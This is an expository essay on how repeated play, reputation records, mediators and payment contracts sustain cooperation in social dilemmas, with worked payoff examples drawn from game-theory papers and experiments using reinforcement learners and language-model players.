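# Repeated play, contracts and mediators: which kinds of cooperation survive a change of partners

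## The dilemma, four remedies, and three ways co-players can change

The prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players, each of whom can cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet two defectors earn less than two cooperators. It is the smallest example of a social dilemma, a game in which all players do better if all cooperate, but each has an individual incentive to defect. Researchers in many disciplines have studied it since the 1950s, often to find out when self-interested players would cooperate.

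People often find ways out of such dilemmas. They deal with the same partner again, so that cheating can be punished later. They ask about a stranger's past, let a third party act for them, or sign an agreement that makes payments depend on conduct. Repeated dealing needs a partner who comes back, whereas an agreement or a third party can make cooperation worthwhile within a single meeting. Which kinds of cooperation survive a change of partners, and what do contracts and mediators need in place of a shared future? The evidence comes from theory, from experiments with people and software agents, and from real trading communities.

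### The game and its payoffs

In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation persuaded two colleagues to play a game of this kind a hundred times in a row. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Albert Tucker then added the story about prisoners to make the idea accessible to an audience of psychologists. In the story, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each leniency for confessing. Staying silent is cooperation, and confessing is defection.

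Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, a comparison of the four remedies with language models as the players, give the game these payoffs, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row earns 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Column defects, Row earns 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection earns Row one more point whatever Column does, so game theorists say that it strictly dominates cooperation. Column faces the same payoffs, so both defect and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 2 each by cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that each player needs to know only his own payoffs to reason this way.

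In the table, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. The pair earns 4 in total if both cooperate, 3 if one does and 2 if neither does. Players who take turns exploiting each other therefore average 1.5 each per round, less than the 2 each they would earn if both always cooperated.

Many ordinary dealings have this structure. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Bill and Rose each own a cap in the colour the other prefers. Each would most like to have both caps, but if both keep their own, they don't trade. Any market has to overcome or avoid this problem. Larger groups face it too. In the public goods game that Tewolde and colleagues use, three players each decide whether to put one unit into a common pot, which grows by half before they split it evenly. A unit in the pot returns only half a unit to the player who contributed it, so each prefers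 to keep the unit and share in what the others contribute. If all three keep their units, they end with 1 each instead of the 1.5 each that full contribution would have brought.

### Two notions of equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in the table above. Mutual cooperation is not one because either player could earn 3 by defecting. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone, and mutual defection has the lowest total payoff in the table.

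A programmer can get around the dilemma by changing what the players want. If each software agent is rewarded for the earnings of the whole group, the agents will cooperate. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, object that this makes the setting more cooperative but not the agents, which any selfish defector can still exploit. They use "cooperation" only for a socially beneficial equilibrium, in which self-interested agents have no reason to deviate. This stricter definition suits a question about changing partners, because an agent can't be sure of a new partner's motives.

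Nash equilibrium has a weakness in games that unfold over time. A strategy specifies what a player would do in every situation, even those that never arise, but Nash equilibrium requires only that no player would gain by deviating from the start. An equilibrium can therefore rest on a threat that nobody would carry out. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) gives an example from Cleanup, a simulated world where agents eat apples that grow only if a nearby river is clean, but earn nothing for cleaning it. Suppose one agent could offer to pay another to clean. The second agent plans never to clean, even if paid, and the first expects this and makes no offer. Neither would gain by changing its plan alone, so the two plans form a Nash equilibrium. But if a payment were in force, the second agent would rather clean and collect it.

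Subgame perfect equilibrium rules out such cases. It requires that no player gain by deviating at any point in the game, including points that play never reaches. The two notions coincide in a game with one simultaneous move, but they can differ when someone is supposed to punish, pay or accept at a later stage.

### Four remedies

Each of the four remedies embeds the dilemma in a larger game in which cooperation can be an equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues require that players remain free to act as they would in the original game and that the remedy add no new payoffs. Letting players talk beforehand, letting one of them commit publicly to a move, and having an adviser recommend what each should do also meet these conditions, but defection remains the dominant action under all of them.

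In repeated play, the same players meet over many rounds and see what the others did before. Defecting earns an extra point now but may lose the partner's cooperation later. Cooperation that rests on this prospect is called direct reciprocity. Its strength depends on the continuation probability δ, the chance after each round that another follows. At δ = 0.8, a game lasts five rounds on average. The players must not know which round is the last, because defecting in that round can't lose them any later cooperation. The simplest strategy for direct reciprocity is grim trigger, which cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) note in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that two grim-trigger players are in subgame perfect equilibrium if future payoffs count for enough, while two players of the better-known tit-for-tat, who copy each other's previous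 move, are not. Under the payoffs in the table, a tit-for-tat player who retaliates after a single lapse starts an alternation of 3 and 0, which averages 1.5 a round, whereas letting the lapse pass would restore 2 a round. When δ is above one half, she would rather forgive, so her threat to retaliate isn't credible. A grim-trigger player has no reason to forgive, because defecting is the best reply to someone who will defect forever.

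Reputation can sustain cooperation even when players change partners, because each player carries a record of past conduct that new partners can see. Someone who cheats one partner may find the next one unwilling to cooperate. This is called indirect reciprocity, and economists speak of community enforcement when people other than the victim do the punishing. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* gives the example of buyers in an online marketplace who consult a seller's ratings. Designers of such a system have to decide what goes into the record. A list of someone's defections does not distinguish a cheat from a person who refused to cooperate with cheats. To tell them apart, a reader also needs to know about the partners, and perhaps about the partners' partners. Reputation gives players a reason to cooperate only if they have more games to play, whether with the same partner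 or someone else.

A mediator is a third party with a published plan that chooses actions for the players who delegate to it, depending on who delegated. In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator can plan to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. Two players who delegate earn 2 each. A player who delegates while the other defects earns 1, the same as if he had defected himself, so delegating never exposes a player to the payoff of 0. Players are free not to delegate, which Ivanov and colleagues treat as essential. But a player who delegates cannot then act otherwise, so a mediator is stronger than an adviser, whose recommendation a player can ignore. Tewolde compares delegating to a mediator to a driver letting a navigation system choose the route.

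Contracts leave players free to choose their actions but change the payoffs. A contract here is a binding agreement to transfer payoff between players depending on their actions, without adding to the total. In Christoffersen and colleagues' version, one agent proposes a contract and any other can veto it. Their worked example uses the table above with 3 subtracted from every payoff, which doesn't change the incentives. Anyone who defects pays the other player 1.5, and if both defect the payments cancel. A lone defector then gets 1.5 instead of 3, and a lone cooperator gets 1.5 instead of 0. Cooperating now earns more than defecting whether the other player cooperates (2 rather than 1.5) or defects (1.5 rather than 1), so it is the dominant action.

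Lawyers and game theorists also use "contract" for agreements that prescribe the actions themselves. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) distinguishes these from agreements that only transfer rewards, because actions can be harder to specify and enforce. This matters once a task involves more than two labelled moves. A contract that prescribes how to clean a river has to specify what to do in every situation, while one that pays for each clean stretch leaves the method to the cleaner. Both need someone to observe what happened and enforce the agreement. Christoffersen and colleagues build the transfer directly into the agents' rewards, so agents in their model cannot break a contract.

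### Three kinds of change

"A change of partners" can mean three different things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

In rematching, players receive new co-players between rounds of play, usually at random, from a pool that may stay the same. This weakens the incentive behind direct reciprocity. If ten players pair off at random each round, the person I cheat today has a one in nine chance of being my partner tomorrow, and if no record of it follows me, the other eight won't know I cheated. Cooperation can therefore stop being worthwhile even when everyone understands the game perfectly.

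Cross-play means testing an agent with co-players it was not trained or paired with before. The incentives can be just as strong as before, and problems are more likely to come from the agents misunderstanding each other. For example, two agents that learned the game together might fall into the habit of defecting in the first round and cooperating from then on. This barely lowers their payoffs when they play each other. But if one of them plays an unfamiliar agent that uses grim trigger, the opening defection ends cooperation for good, even if the two meet a thousand more times. Tewolde and colleagues use the term somewhat more loosely, for matches between different language models.

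A population can also change its make-up. Agents that earn more may attract more users, or people may copy them, as Tewolde observes of commercial AI systems, and the kind of co-player one is likely to meet changes accordingly. Theorists often represent this with replicator dynamics, a model of selection in which strategies that earn more become more common. The payoff table gives a simple case. Let a share *p* of a large population always cooperate and the rest always defect, with random meetings and no remedy in place. Then:

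- a cooperator earns 2*p* on average;
- a defector earns 3*p* + (1 − *p*), which is 1 + 2*p*.

Defectors earn one point more than cooperators at every value of *p*, so their share of the population keeps growing. The average payoff is 1 + *p*, which falls towards 1 as cooperators disappear, even though no individual changes its behaviour. To last under this pressure, a remedy has to make cooperators earn at least as much as the defectors around them.

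A remedy may survive one of these changes and fail another. The fine of 1.5 applies within a single meeting, so rematching alone does not weaken it, but if a newcomer misreads the terms or refuses to sign, both players face the original payoffs again. Grim trigger, by contrast, can sustain cooperation in a lasting pair but has little effect once pairs dissolve. Records are designed for rematching, but they protect no one in a population that has filled with players who do not read them. A claim that some form of cooperation is robust to new partners is therefore of little use unless it is clear which change is meant.

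### Two senses of learning

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from software, and "learning agent" covers two quite different things there.

A reinforcement learner has a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions given what the agent observes. As the agent plays and collects rewards, an algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Ivanov and colleagues train each agent separately, using only its own experience. Christoffersen and colleagues run a million steps of training on the prisoner's dilemma. Because an agent's policy adapts to the habits of the co-players it trains with, an unfamiliar co-player can be a severe test.

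A language-model agent starts from a network that its developer has already trained, mostly on text. In this kind of experiment, the weights, the numbers that training produced, stay fixed during play. Only the prompt, the text that the model receives before each decision, changes from round to round. It contains the rules and usually some history, which covers the past three rounds in the main experiments of Tewolde and colleagues. The model can respond to a betrayal that appears in this history, but without the history it behaves as it did at the start. The only other way to adapt is through selection, when users or a simulated process drop the models that earn little. This changes the population, although no model in it has learned anything.

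This difference affects how to interpret a failure to cooperate. A reinforcement learner that keeps defecting under a contract may not have found the better policy during training, so more training or a better training method could help. A language model that defects under the same contract was given the terms in its prompt, and has either misinterpreted them or reasoned that they do not make cooperation worthwhile. Playing more rounds will help only if the history in its prompt gives it a reason to choose differently.

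## What theory says about repeated play when partners change

Against grim trigger, a player who defects earns 3 once and then 1 in every later round, instead of 2 throughout. She gains 1 now and loses 1 in each later round. The game reaches the next round with probability δ, the one after with probability δ², and so on, so her expected loss is δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ). She does at least as well by cooperating if this loss is at least 1, which requires δ to be at least 1/2. Economists usually read δ as a discount factor, the weight a player puts on the next round's payoff, which leaves the algebra unchanged. They call players with a high δ patient.

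Now suppose each pair breaks up with probability *q* after every round, for reasons unrelated to anyone's conduct, and new partners know nothing about each other. A defector still gains 1, but her loss lasts only while the game continues and the pair stays together, which happens with probability δ(1 − *q*) each round. After a breakup, she meets someone who expects her to cooperate, so she is no worse off than if she had always cooperated. The condition for cooperation becomes δ(1 − *q*) ≥ 1/2. At δ = 0.8, cooperation fails once *q* exceeds 0.375.

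This means a new pair must play at least two rounds together on average. It doesn't matter whether their play stops because the game ends or because they separate. When *q* is above one half, partners change too often for any level of patience δ to sustain cooperation.

### When a cheat can leave

So far, partnerships have ended by chance. If players can instead leave when they like, a player can defect, leave at once and do the same to the next partner. If everyone else plays grim trigger, she earns 3 in every round while honest players earn 2, however high δ is. Berker and Conitzer (2024) call such players serial defectors in *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts*. They expect the problem to be especially relevant to software such as trading bots, which might hide their identity more easily than people can.

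The harshest punishment a victim can impose is to end the relationship, since the cheat would leave rather than accept anything worse. Players are therefore deterred from cheating only by what they would lose in starting again with someone new. In Berker and Conitzer's model, all players follow the same planned sequence of actions with each new partner and leave anyone who departs from it. The best sequences begin with several rounds of low payoffs, which they call a hazing period, and then move permanently to the best available cooperation.

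To apply their condition to the payoff table, suppose new partners both defect for one round and cooperate afterwards. A serial cheat earns 1, then 3, then 1 again with someone new, an average of 2, which is what an honest player earns in each round after the first. Because the cheat gets her 3 early, any impatience makes cheating more profitable. If new partners defect for two rounds instead, she averages only 5/3. She gains 1 by cheating and loses 1 in each of the next two rounds, so cooperation holds if δ + δ² ≥ 1, which requires δ of at least about 0.62. Adding more initial rounds of defection lowers the threshold towards 1/2, the figure for a pair that cannot separate, but wastes more rounds.

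Hazing wastes a considerable number of points. At δ = 0.8, a player can expect 10 points over the whole game if everyone cooperates from the start and 5 if everyone always defects. Two rounds of hazing reduce the 10 to 8.2. If pairs also break up by chance with probability *q* = 0.2, players go through hazing repeatedly, and the total falls to about 7. Once *q* exceeds about 0.23, two rounds of hazing no longer deter cheating.

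Partners can give up less at the start if the game has an intermediate level of cooperation. In Berker and Conitzer's example, two partners can each earn 4, 5 or 8 points a round, and cheating at the top level yields 14. The start must lose them more than the 6 points that a cheat gains. Compared with two rounds at 8, playing one round at 4 and one at 5 loses 7 points, whereas two rounds at 4 would lose 8. Berker and Conitzer prove that finding the start that loses the fewest points is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method is fast in every case, although their algorithms run quickly in practice. *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* (2025) drops the requirement that both partners follow the same plan, and shows that different plans can leave both better off even in a symmetric game.

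Economists had already found that relationships need a gradual start when people can leave them. Berker and Conitzer credit, among others, Ghosh and Ray (1996) and Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara's study of the prisoner's dilemma (2009). An obvious objection to planned hazing is that any two strangers would both gain by skipping it, and if everyone did, serial cheating would pay again. Real uncertainty about the stranger gives them a reason for caution. Ghosh and Ray's model includes some players who always defect, and Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?*, explain that such players can help by making others reluctant to cheat a good partner and go back to the pool.

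A trader on an online platform can also escape a bad reputation by taking a new name. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) describes Friedman and Resnick's remedy, in which newcomers cooperate while established players sometimes defect on them.

### Contagion among strangers

A slow start works only if partners can stay together afterwards. If players are instead paired at random each round and never learn whom they are facing, a victim can't find the person who cheated her. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) nevertheless gives an example in which a community sustains cooperation even though each member knows only what happened in his own matches.

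The strategy is to cooperate until you see a defection, whether your own or a partner's, and then defect on everyone. A victim then defects on people who had nothing to do with the original defection, they do the same to others, and cooperation collapses. The collapse eventually reaches whoever started it, and fear of that is supposed to keep everyone cooperating.

In an example with four players, Ana defects on Ben in the first round, while Cal and Dee cooperate with each other.

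1. In the first round Ana earns 3. She and Ben will defect from now on, but Cal and Dee have noticed nothing.
2. In the second round Ana meets Ben again with probability 1/3. Both earn 1, and the defection spreads no further. With probability 2/3 she meets Cal or Dee and earns another 3, while Ben defects on the other one.
3. Once Cal and Dee have both met a defector, all four players defect and earn 1 in every remaining round.

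Write *V* for what Ana expects to earn from the second round onwards. Then

*V* = 1/3 × (1 + δ*V*) + 2/3 × (3 + δ/(1 − δ)).

At δ = 0.8, *V* is about 6.8, so defecting earns Ana 3 + 0.8 × 6.8, or roughly 8.5, compared with 10 for cooperating. The two payoffs are equal at a threshold of about δ = 0.69, compared with 0.5 for a fixed pair. Anonymity makes cooperation harder because Ana can exploit a second victim before the collapse reaches her.

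But Ana has something to fear only if Ben really does start defecting on innocent people. *Lecture 16*, a set of course slides on these models (Pei, 2023), separates two requirements: a player who has seen only cooperation must prefer to cooperate, and a player who has seen a defection must prefer to defect. We can call these the deterrence condition and the punishment condition. If both hold, the strategies form a sequential equilibrium, a concept related to subgame perfect equilibrium for games in which players see different things and must act on beliefs about what they haven't seen.

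Defecting in the second round earns Ben 1 point more than cooperating, whomever he meets. But if he meets Cal or Dee and cooperates, one player will still cooperate in the third round. Ben then has a one in three chance of meeting that player and earning 3 instead of 1, an expected gain of 2/3 of a point. He meets Cal or Dee with probability 2/3, so his expected loss from punishing is 4δ/9, which is always less than the 1 point he gains by defecting. Ben therefore defects, and the threat to Ana is credible.

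The threat can fail when the temptation to defect is small. Suppose a lone defector earns 2.1 instead of 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0.9 instead of 0. Punishing then gains Ben only 0.1, while his expected loss at δ = 0.8 is about 0.2, so he would rather keep cooperating and benefit from the cooperation that remains. Ana can work this out, so she has no reason to fear a collapse.

Kandori's theorem, as Pei states it, avoids the problem by requiring that a lone cooperator lose enough. Ben then defects to protect himself, in case his next partner is the person who cheated him. In the mild version of the four-player game, a lone cooperator would have to earn about 0.6 or less. Ben's chance of meeting the cheater next is 1/3 with four players but only 1/99 with a hundred, so the required loss grows with the population. Pei calls the loss required in big groups implausibly large.

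### Softer punishment, and how large a group can be

Ellison solved this in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994) by making the punishment milder. After each round, everyone sees the same random number. If it is high enough, they all ignore the past and return to cooperating. The chance of such an amnesty weakens deterrence, but it also gives a victim less reason to hold back from punishing, because there is less future cooperation to preserve. Pei's slides reproduce the proof that, in any prisoner's dilemma and any finite population, some chance of amnesty both deters defection and makes victims willing to punish, provided players are sufficiently patient.

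In the mild game with four players, deterrence requires an effective δ of at least 0.21, and punishing is worthwhile as long as the effective δ is no higher than about 0.41. When δ = 0.8, the players can lower the effective δ to 0.21 by continuing the punishment with probability 0.26 after each round and otherwise granting an amnesty. Ben is then willing to punish, and Ana has no incentive to defect first.

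Ellison also found a way to do without the public random number. The players treat the game as several separate games played in rotation. With five games, one for each weekday, a defection on a Monday affects only later Mondays. The punishment is still permanent, but each round of it matters less because the rounds are further apart. The next Monday counts for 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 0.33, as much as the current one, which lies between the two limits.

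Duffy and Xie (2016), in *Group size and cooperation among strangers*, calculate that twelve players with δ = 0.9 are patient enough to meet the deterrence condition under the original payoff table. In discounted terms, a defector meets people who still cooperate in about 30% of rounds, so she averages about 1.6 a round, compared with 2 for cooperating. The punishment condition also holds, because a victim who defects in the next round gains 1 and expects to lose about 0.6 later.

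At any fixed δ, deterrence weakens as the population grows, because a defector can exploit more people before the collapse reaches her. But the number of defectors roughly doubles each round at first, so the delay grows only with the logarithm of the population. Twenty doublings reach a million people. Sugaya and Wolitzky's condition is that (1 − δ) log *N* must be small, where *N* is the number of players. The game's expected length, 1/(1 − δ), therefore has to be long compared with log *N*, but it can still be too short for most pairs to meet twice. If each victim could punish only the person who had cheated him, the game would have to be long compared with *N*.

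Under Kandori's strategy, a single accidental defection ends cooperation permanently. Ellison's amnesties keep cooperation nearly complete if accidents are rare and independent. In his version without the random number, cooperation still breaks down eventually, but sufficiently patient players lose little because the breakdown comes late. Fudenberg and Wolitzky, in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, find that the benefits of a forgiving form of contagion fall faster than those of a fixed partnership as mistakes become more common or defection more tempting. They conclude that community enforcement has a comparative advantage where little is at stake.

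### When punishing hurts the punisher

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player punishes by doing what pays in the current round anyway. Deb and González-Díaz (2019), in *Enforcing social norms*, study trade in which this isn't so. A seller chooses high or low effort, and a buyer who can't see the effort chooses an expensive or a cheap product. The seller's payoff comes first:

| | Buys expensive | Buys cheap |
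|---|---|---|
| High effort | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |
| Low effort | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

The seller always earns more from low effort. But the buyer wants the expensive product if the seller has worked hard, so the buyer loses by refusing it when most sellers are honest.

Suppose ten sellers and ten buyers meet at random, and one seller cheats in the first round. His victim will meet an honest seller next time with probability 0.9, so she earns 1.7 on average if she buys the expensive product again and only 0.9 if she switches to the cheap one. Switching would also turn an honest seller into another cheat, which would reduce her later earnings. She therefore has no reason to punish, now or in the long run, and simple contagion never begins. Deb and González-Díaz prove that simple contagion fails for this reason whenever there are more than two players on each side, however patient they are.

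The solution is to delay the punishment. Play starts with a long phase of honest trade, during which a buyer who is cheated carries on as before. In a shorter second phase, sellers openly make low effort and buyers still pay for the expensive product. Honest trade then resumes for good. A buyer cheated in the first phase starts refusing expensive products only when that phase ends. By then she believes that the culprit has been cheating since the first round and has cheated almost every other buyer. She expects those buyers to start refusing too, so her own refusal hardly affects the outcome and she may as well protect herself.

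The middle phase deals with the unlikely case of a buyer who met a cheat in every opening round. She can infer that it was the same seller each time and that no other buyer knows, so she might keep quiet to preserve honest trade. But the seller doesn't know that he kept meeting her, and he will go on cheating when honest trade resumes. She therefore expects honest trade to collapse whatever she does, and a long enough period of low effort makes it worthwhile for her to stop paying for quality immediately.

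If players are patient enough, these early losses hardly affect their average payoff. Deb and González-Díaz extend the method to a wide class of games that have a strict Nash equilibrium, one in which a player who alone changes action is worse off. In a large enough population, sufficiently patient players can come arbitrarily close to any feasible payoffs that are better for both sides than that equilibrium. Contagion therefore does not depend on the special structure of the prisoner's dilemma. The method is demanding, though, because players must agree on when each phase ends, and all who meet a defection must suppose that defection began with a seller in the first round.

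### A few players who always defect

All these results about contagion assume that everyone would cooperate if it were in their interest. Ellison acknowledged that a single player who always defected would make cooperation collapse under his strategies, and that this mattered more in practice than occasional mistakes. Such a player would start the collapse again after an amnesty. If each player independently has a 1% chance of always defecting, the probability that a group contains no such player is 0.37 for a hundred players and less than one in 20,000 for a thousand.

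Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, prove that no strategy can sustain cooperation in a large anonymous group with a few bad players if the number of bad players is sufficiently uncertain. A rational player can imitate a bad one, and because nobody can tell them apart, the others respond exactly as they would if the group had one more bad player. The rational player is therefore deterred only if one more bad player would noticeably reduce cooperation.

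In the original payoff table, defecting gains a player 1 and a partner's cooperation is worth 2. With these payoffs, players would be deterred from imitating bad players, however many there are, only if each additional bad player cut the frequency of cooperation by at least half. Ten bad players would then reduce cooperation to less than a thousandth of its frequency without them.

A group that instead overlooks the first ten defectors and collapses at the eleventh can still give rational players a reason to defect. If each of a thousand players has a 1% chance of being bad, the probability that exactly ten of a rational player's partners-to-be are bad is only about one in eight, and only then does her defection cause the collapse. Otherwise she gains 1 a round by defecting, so her expected gain is larger than the most she can expect to lose. Everyone else can reason in the same way.

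Sugaya and Wolitzky's bound makes this precise for any strategy and any degree of patience. In that population of a thousand, rational players can average at most about 1.25 a round in equilibrium, compared with 2 under full cooperation and 1 under universal defection. For ten thousand players with the same 1% chance, the limit is about 1.08. The result depends on uncertainty about the number of bad players. If the players knew that this number was even, the bound would place no useful limit on their payoffs, although Sugaya and Wolitzky regard such cases as artificial.

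I think this is more damaging to contagion than the problem of mistakes, because it adds such a modest assumption. Heller and Mohlin (2018), in *Observations on Cooperation*, reach a similar conclusion in a different model, with an infinite population and a small share of players committed to fixed habits. They then ask what cooperation can be recovered when players see a record of some of a partner's past actions.

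Smaller groups offer some protection. In their earlier working paper, Sugaya and Wolitzky find that if each player is bad with probability ε, the best group size is on the order of 1/ε, or about a hundred when ε is 1%. A larger group offers more opportunities for trade but is more likely to contain someone who ruins it, so even very patient people have a reason to trade in a small group.

Letting players recognise each other helps if they are patient enough for each pair to meet many times, which takes a game that is long compared with *N*. They can then treat every partner separately, so a bad player spoils only his own relationships. Among less patient players, news about who is bad spreads too slowly, because each of them learns about only one partner per round. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that cooperation is impossible if the game is short compared with √*N*. In *Bad apples in symmetric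 repeated games* (2023), they extend the pessimistic result to some games in which players can reward and punish individuals. For example, voluntary contributions to a public good are impossible in a large population if the bad players never contribute, even when the others can direct payments to those who do.

Conversation makes a much larger difference in the prisoner's dilemma. Sugaya and Wolitzky let partners talk before each round and share blacklists of people they believe have cheated a rational player. Each player then defects only against people on her list. Names spread through the population about as fast as contagion did, so the game again needs to be long only compared with log *N*. A few bad players also no longer end cooperation among everyone else.

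## What theory says about records that follow a player

Blacklists spread only as fast as people meet and talk. A record could instead let every new partner look up what a player did in the previous round and defect on anyone who defected. Under the original payoff table, a cheat would then gain 1 and lose her next partner's cooperation, which is worth 2. Cheating brings no net gain if 2δ ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1/2, the same threshold as for a pair that never separates. Population size and the chance of meeting the same partner again no longer matter.

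A record deters defection only if the next partner wants to punish the defector. He may not want to, because she has done him no harm and defecting on her may hurt his own record.

### Image scoring

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, modelled how cooperation evolves when players have public scores. Two players meet at random, and one can give up some of her payoff to give the other a larger benefit. Each player's score starts at zero, rises by one when she helps and falls by one when she refuses. Her strategy is the lowest score a recipient can have and still get her help. In one simulation, 100 players had 2.5 meetings each per generation, so the same pair hardly ever met twice, and players who earned more left more offspring. Helpers gave up a tenth of what recipients gained. After 166 generations, every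 player helped anyone with a score of zero or higher.

Nowak and Sigmund also solved a simpler version, in which the score reflects only a player's last decision. In a long game, a player has, on average, one chance to receive help between one decision about whether to help and the next. Helping therefore leaves her better off if the benefit of being helped, multiplied by the chance that the other player knows her score, is greater than what she gives up by helping. In the payoff table, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises her partner's by 2, so more than half of all partners would have to know her score.

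The flaw in image scoring, which Nowak and Sigmund acknowledge, is that a player who refuses to help a low scorer lowers his own score. Under the payoff table, defecting on a cheat gains him 1 and loses him 2δ, the same as defecting on an honest partner. At δ = 0.8 he does best to cooperate with everyone, including cheats. If δ is below 1/2, he does best to defect on everyone. He is willing to treat the two differently only when δ is exactly 1/2, because he is then indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020) make the general point in *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records* that nobody ever has a strict incentive to follow an image-scoring strategy.

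This weakness shows up in Nowak and Sigmund's longer simulations, which include occasional mutations. Once defectors have disappeared, players who help everyone do as well as players who discriminate, so those who help everyone can become more common by chance. Defectors then return to exploit them, discriminators drive the defectors out, and the cycle repeats. Cooperation lasted much longer in simulations without players who help everyone.

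### Standing

An older rule, which goes back to Robert Sugden's book *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare* (1986), excuses justified defection. Everyone starts in good standing. A player loses it by defecting on someone in good standing and regains it by cooperating. A player in good standing who defects on someone in bad standing stays in good standing.

To compare the rules, suppose four players change partners each round. Ana defects against Ben in the first round. After that, everyone cooperates with partners whose record is good and defects against the rest. Under image scoring, a player's record is good if they cooperated the last time they played.

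| Round | Pairs | Image scoring | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana–Ben, Cal–Dee | Ana defects on Ben. Ana's record turns bad. | Ana defects on Ben. Ana's standing turns bad. |
| 2 | Ana–Cal, Ben–Dee | Cal defects on Ana. Ana's record recovers, but Cal's turns bad. | Cal defects on Ana. Ana's standing recovers, and Cal's stays good. |
| 3 | Ana–Dee, Ben–Cal | Ben defects on Cal. Cal's record recovers, but Ben's turns bad. | Everyone cooperates. |
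| 4 | Ana–Ben, Cal–Dee | Ana defects on Ben. Ben's record recovers, but Ana's turns bad. | Everyone cooperates. |

Under image scoring, the bad record passes from Ana to Cal to Ben and back to Ana, and it will keep circulating. Cal and Ben each lose a partner's cooperation for following the rule. Under standing, the refusals end in the second round.

Under standing, Cal and Ana also both strictly prefer to follow the rule if δ is above 1/2. Cal gains 1 by defecting on Ana and loses nothing later. Ana earns 0 instead of 1 by cooperating with Cal, but this restores Dee's cooperation in the third round, which is worth 2δ to Ana.

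The table would look the same if Ana's first defection had been an accident. *A tale of two defectors* (Panchanathan and Boyd, 2003) shows that once players make errors, standing can support indirect reciprocity but image scoring cannot. Standing is also evolutionarily stable, meaning a rare alternative strategy cannot spread in a population that uses it.

### How much a record has to contain

In the third round, Ben has to judge whether Cal's defection was justified. He can't tell from a list of Cal's own actions, which economists call first-order information. He also needs higher-order information about Ana's standing at the time, which depends on the standing of her earlier partners, and so on. Here Ben knows what happened because he was Ana's victim, but in a large population he usually wouldn't know.

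In Kandori's 1992 paper on community enforcement, each player carries a label that partners can see, so nobody has to trace the chain back through past matches. After a match, the new labels depend only on the two players' actions and their current labels. In the example, a label of "good" or "bad" is enough if someone updates Cal's while Ana's is still visible. But whoever updates the labels must see both actions and both labels, and Clark and colleagues doubt that many groups could manage this without a central record-keeper or some physical mark on those in bad standing.

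Takahashi (2010), in *Community enforcement when players observe partners' past play*, proves that first-order information is enough to sustain cooperation, using strategies that leave players always indifferent between cooperating and defecting. With the original payoffs and δ = 0.8, players could always cooperate with someone who cooperated last time, and cooperate with probability 0.375 with someone who defected. A defection then lowers the next partner's chance of cooperating by 0.625, so the defector loses 0.8 × 0.625 × 2 = 1 point, exactly what she gained. Cal would gain and lose equally by punishing Ana, so he is willing to do it. Each defection leads to only 0.625 further defections on average, so the chain of defections eventually ends.

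However, indifferent players have no reason to take any trouble, so Takahashi's result fails if looking up a partner's past costs anything, as Awaya (2014) points out in *Community enforcement with observation costs*. Awaya restores cooperation by letting players talk to each other.

The equilibrium is also fragile because it depends on the exact payoffs. In Heller and Mohlin's model, a few players have fixed habits, so a partner's record is a clue to what he will do next. If the gain from defecting depends on the partner's action, players with such a clue are no longer indifferent between cooperating and defecting. They stay indifferent under the original payoff table only because the gain is 1 whether the partner cooperates or defects, and even a slight difference between the two gains would change that.

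The effect of changing the payoffs depends on whether defecting becomes more tempting against a defector or against a cooperator. Suppose a lone cooperator earns −1 instead of 0. Defecting now gains 1 against a cooperator and 2 against a defector. If a defection on a player's record lowers their later payoffs by 1.5, the player strictly prefers to cooperate with people who will cooperate and to defect on people who will defect. With first-order records, this loss is the same whoever the partner was, so it can produce that behavior only if defecting is more tempting against a defector. If defecting is more tempting against a cooperator, players would rather cooperate with those who have the worst records, and a bad record becomes an advantage. Heller and Mohlin prove that universal defection is then the only equilibrium in their main model.

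In the favourable case, there is an equilibrium in which each player sees a small random sample of the partner's past actions. Players cooperate if the sample contains no defections and defect if it contains at least two. If it contains exactly one, they sometimes defect, just often enough to keep the later loss from defecting at the level the equilibrium requires.

Clark and colleagues study a more permanent record, a count of all the times a player has defected. The system sometimes records cooperation as defection, so errors also add to the count. Two players cooperate if both counts are below a limit, and otherwise both defect. A player who reaches the limit has a bad record for life, and newcomers with clean records replace players who leave. Justified defections still add to the punisher's count, as in image scoring, but he can make some of them and stay below the limit.

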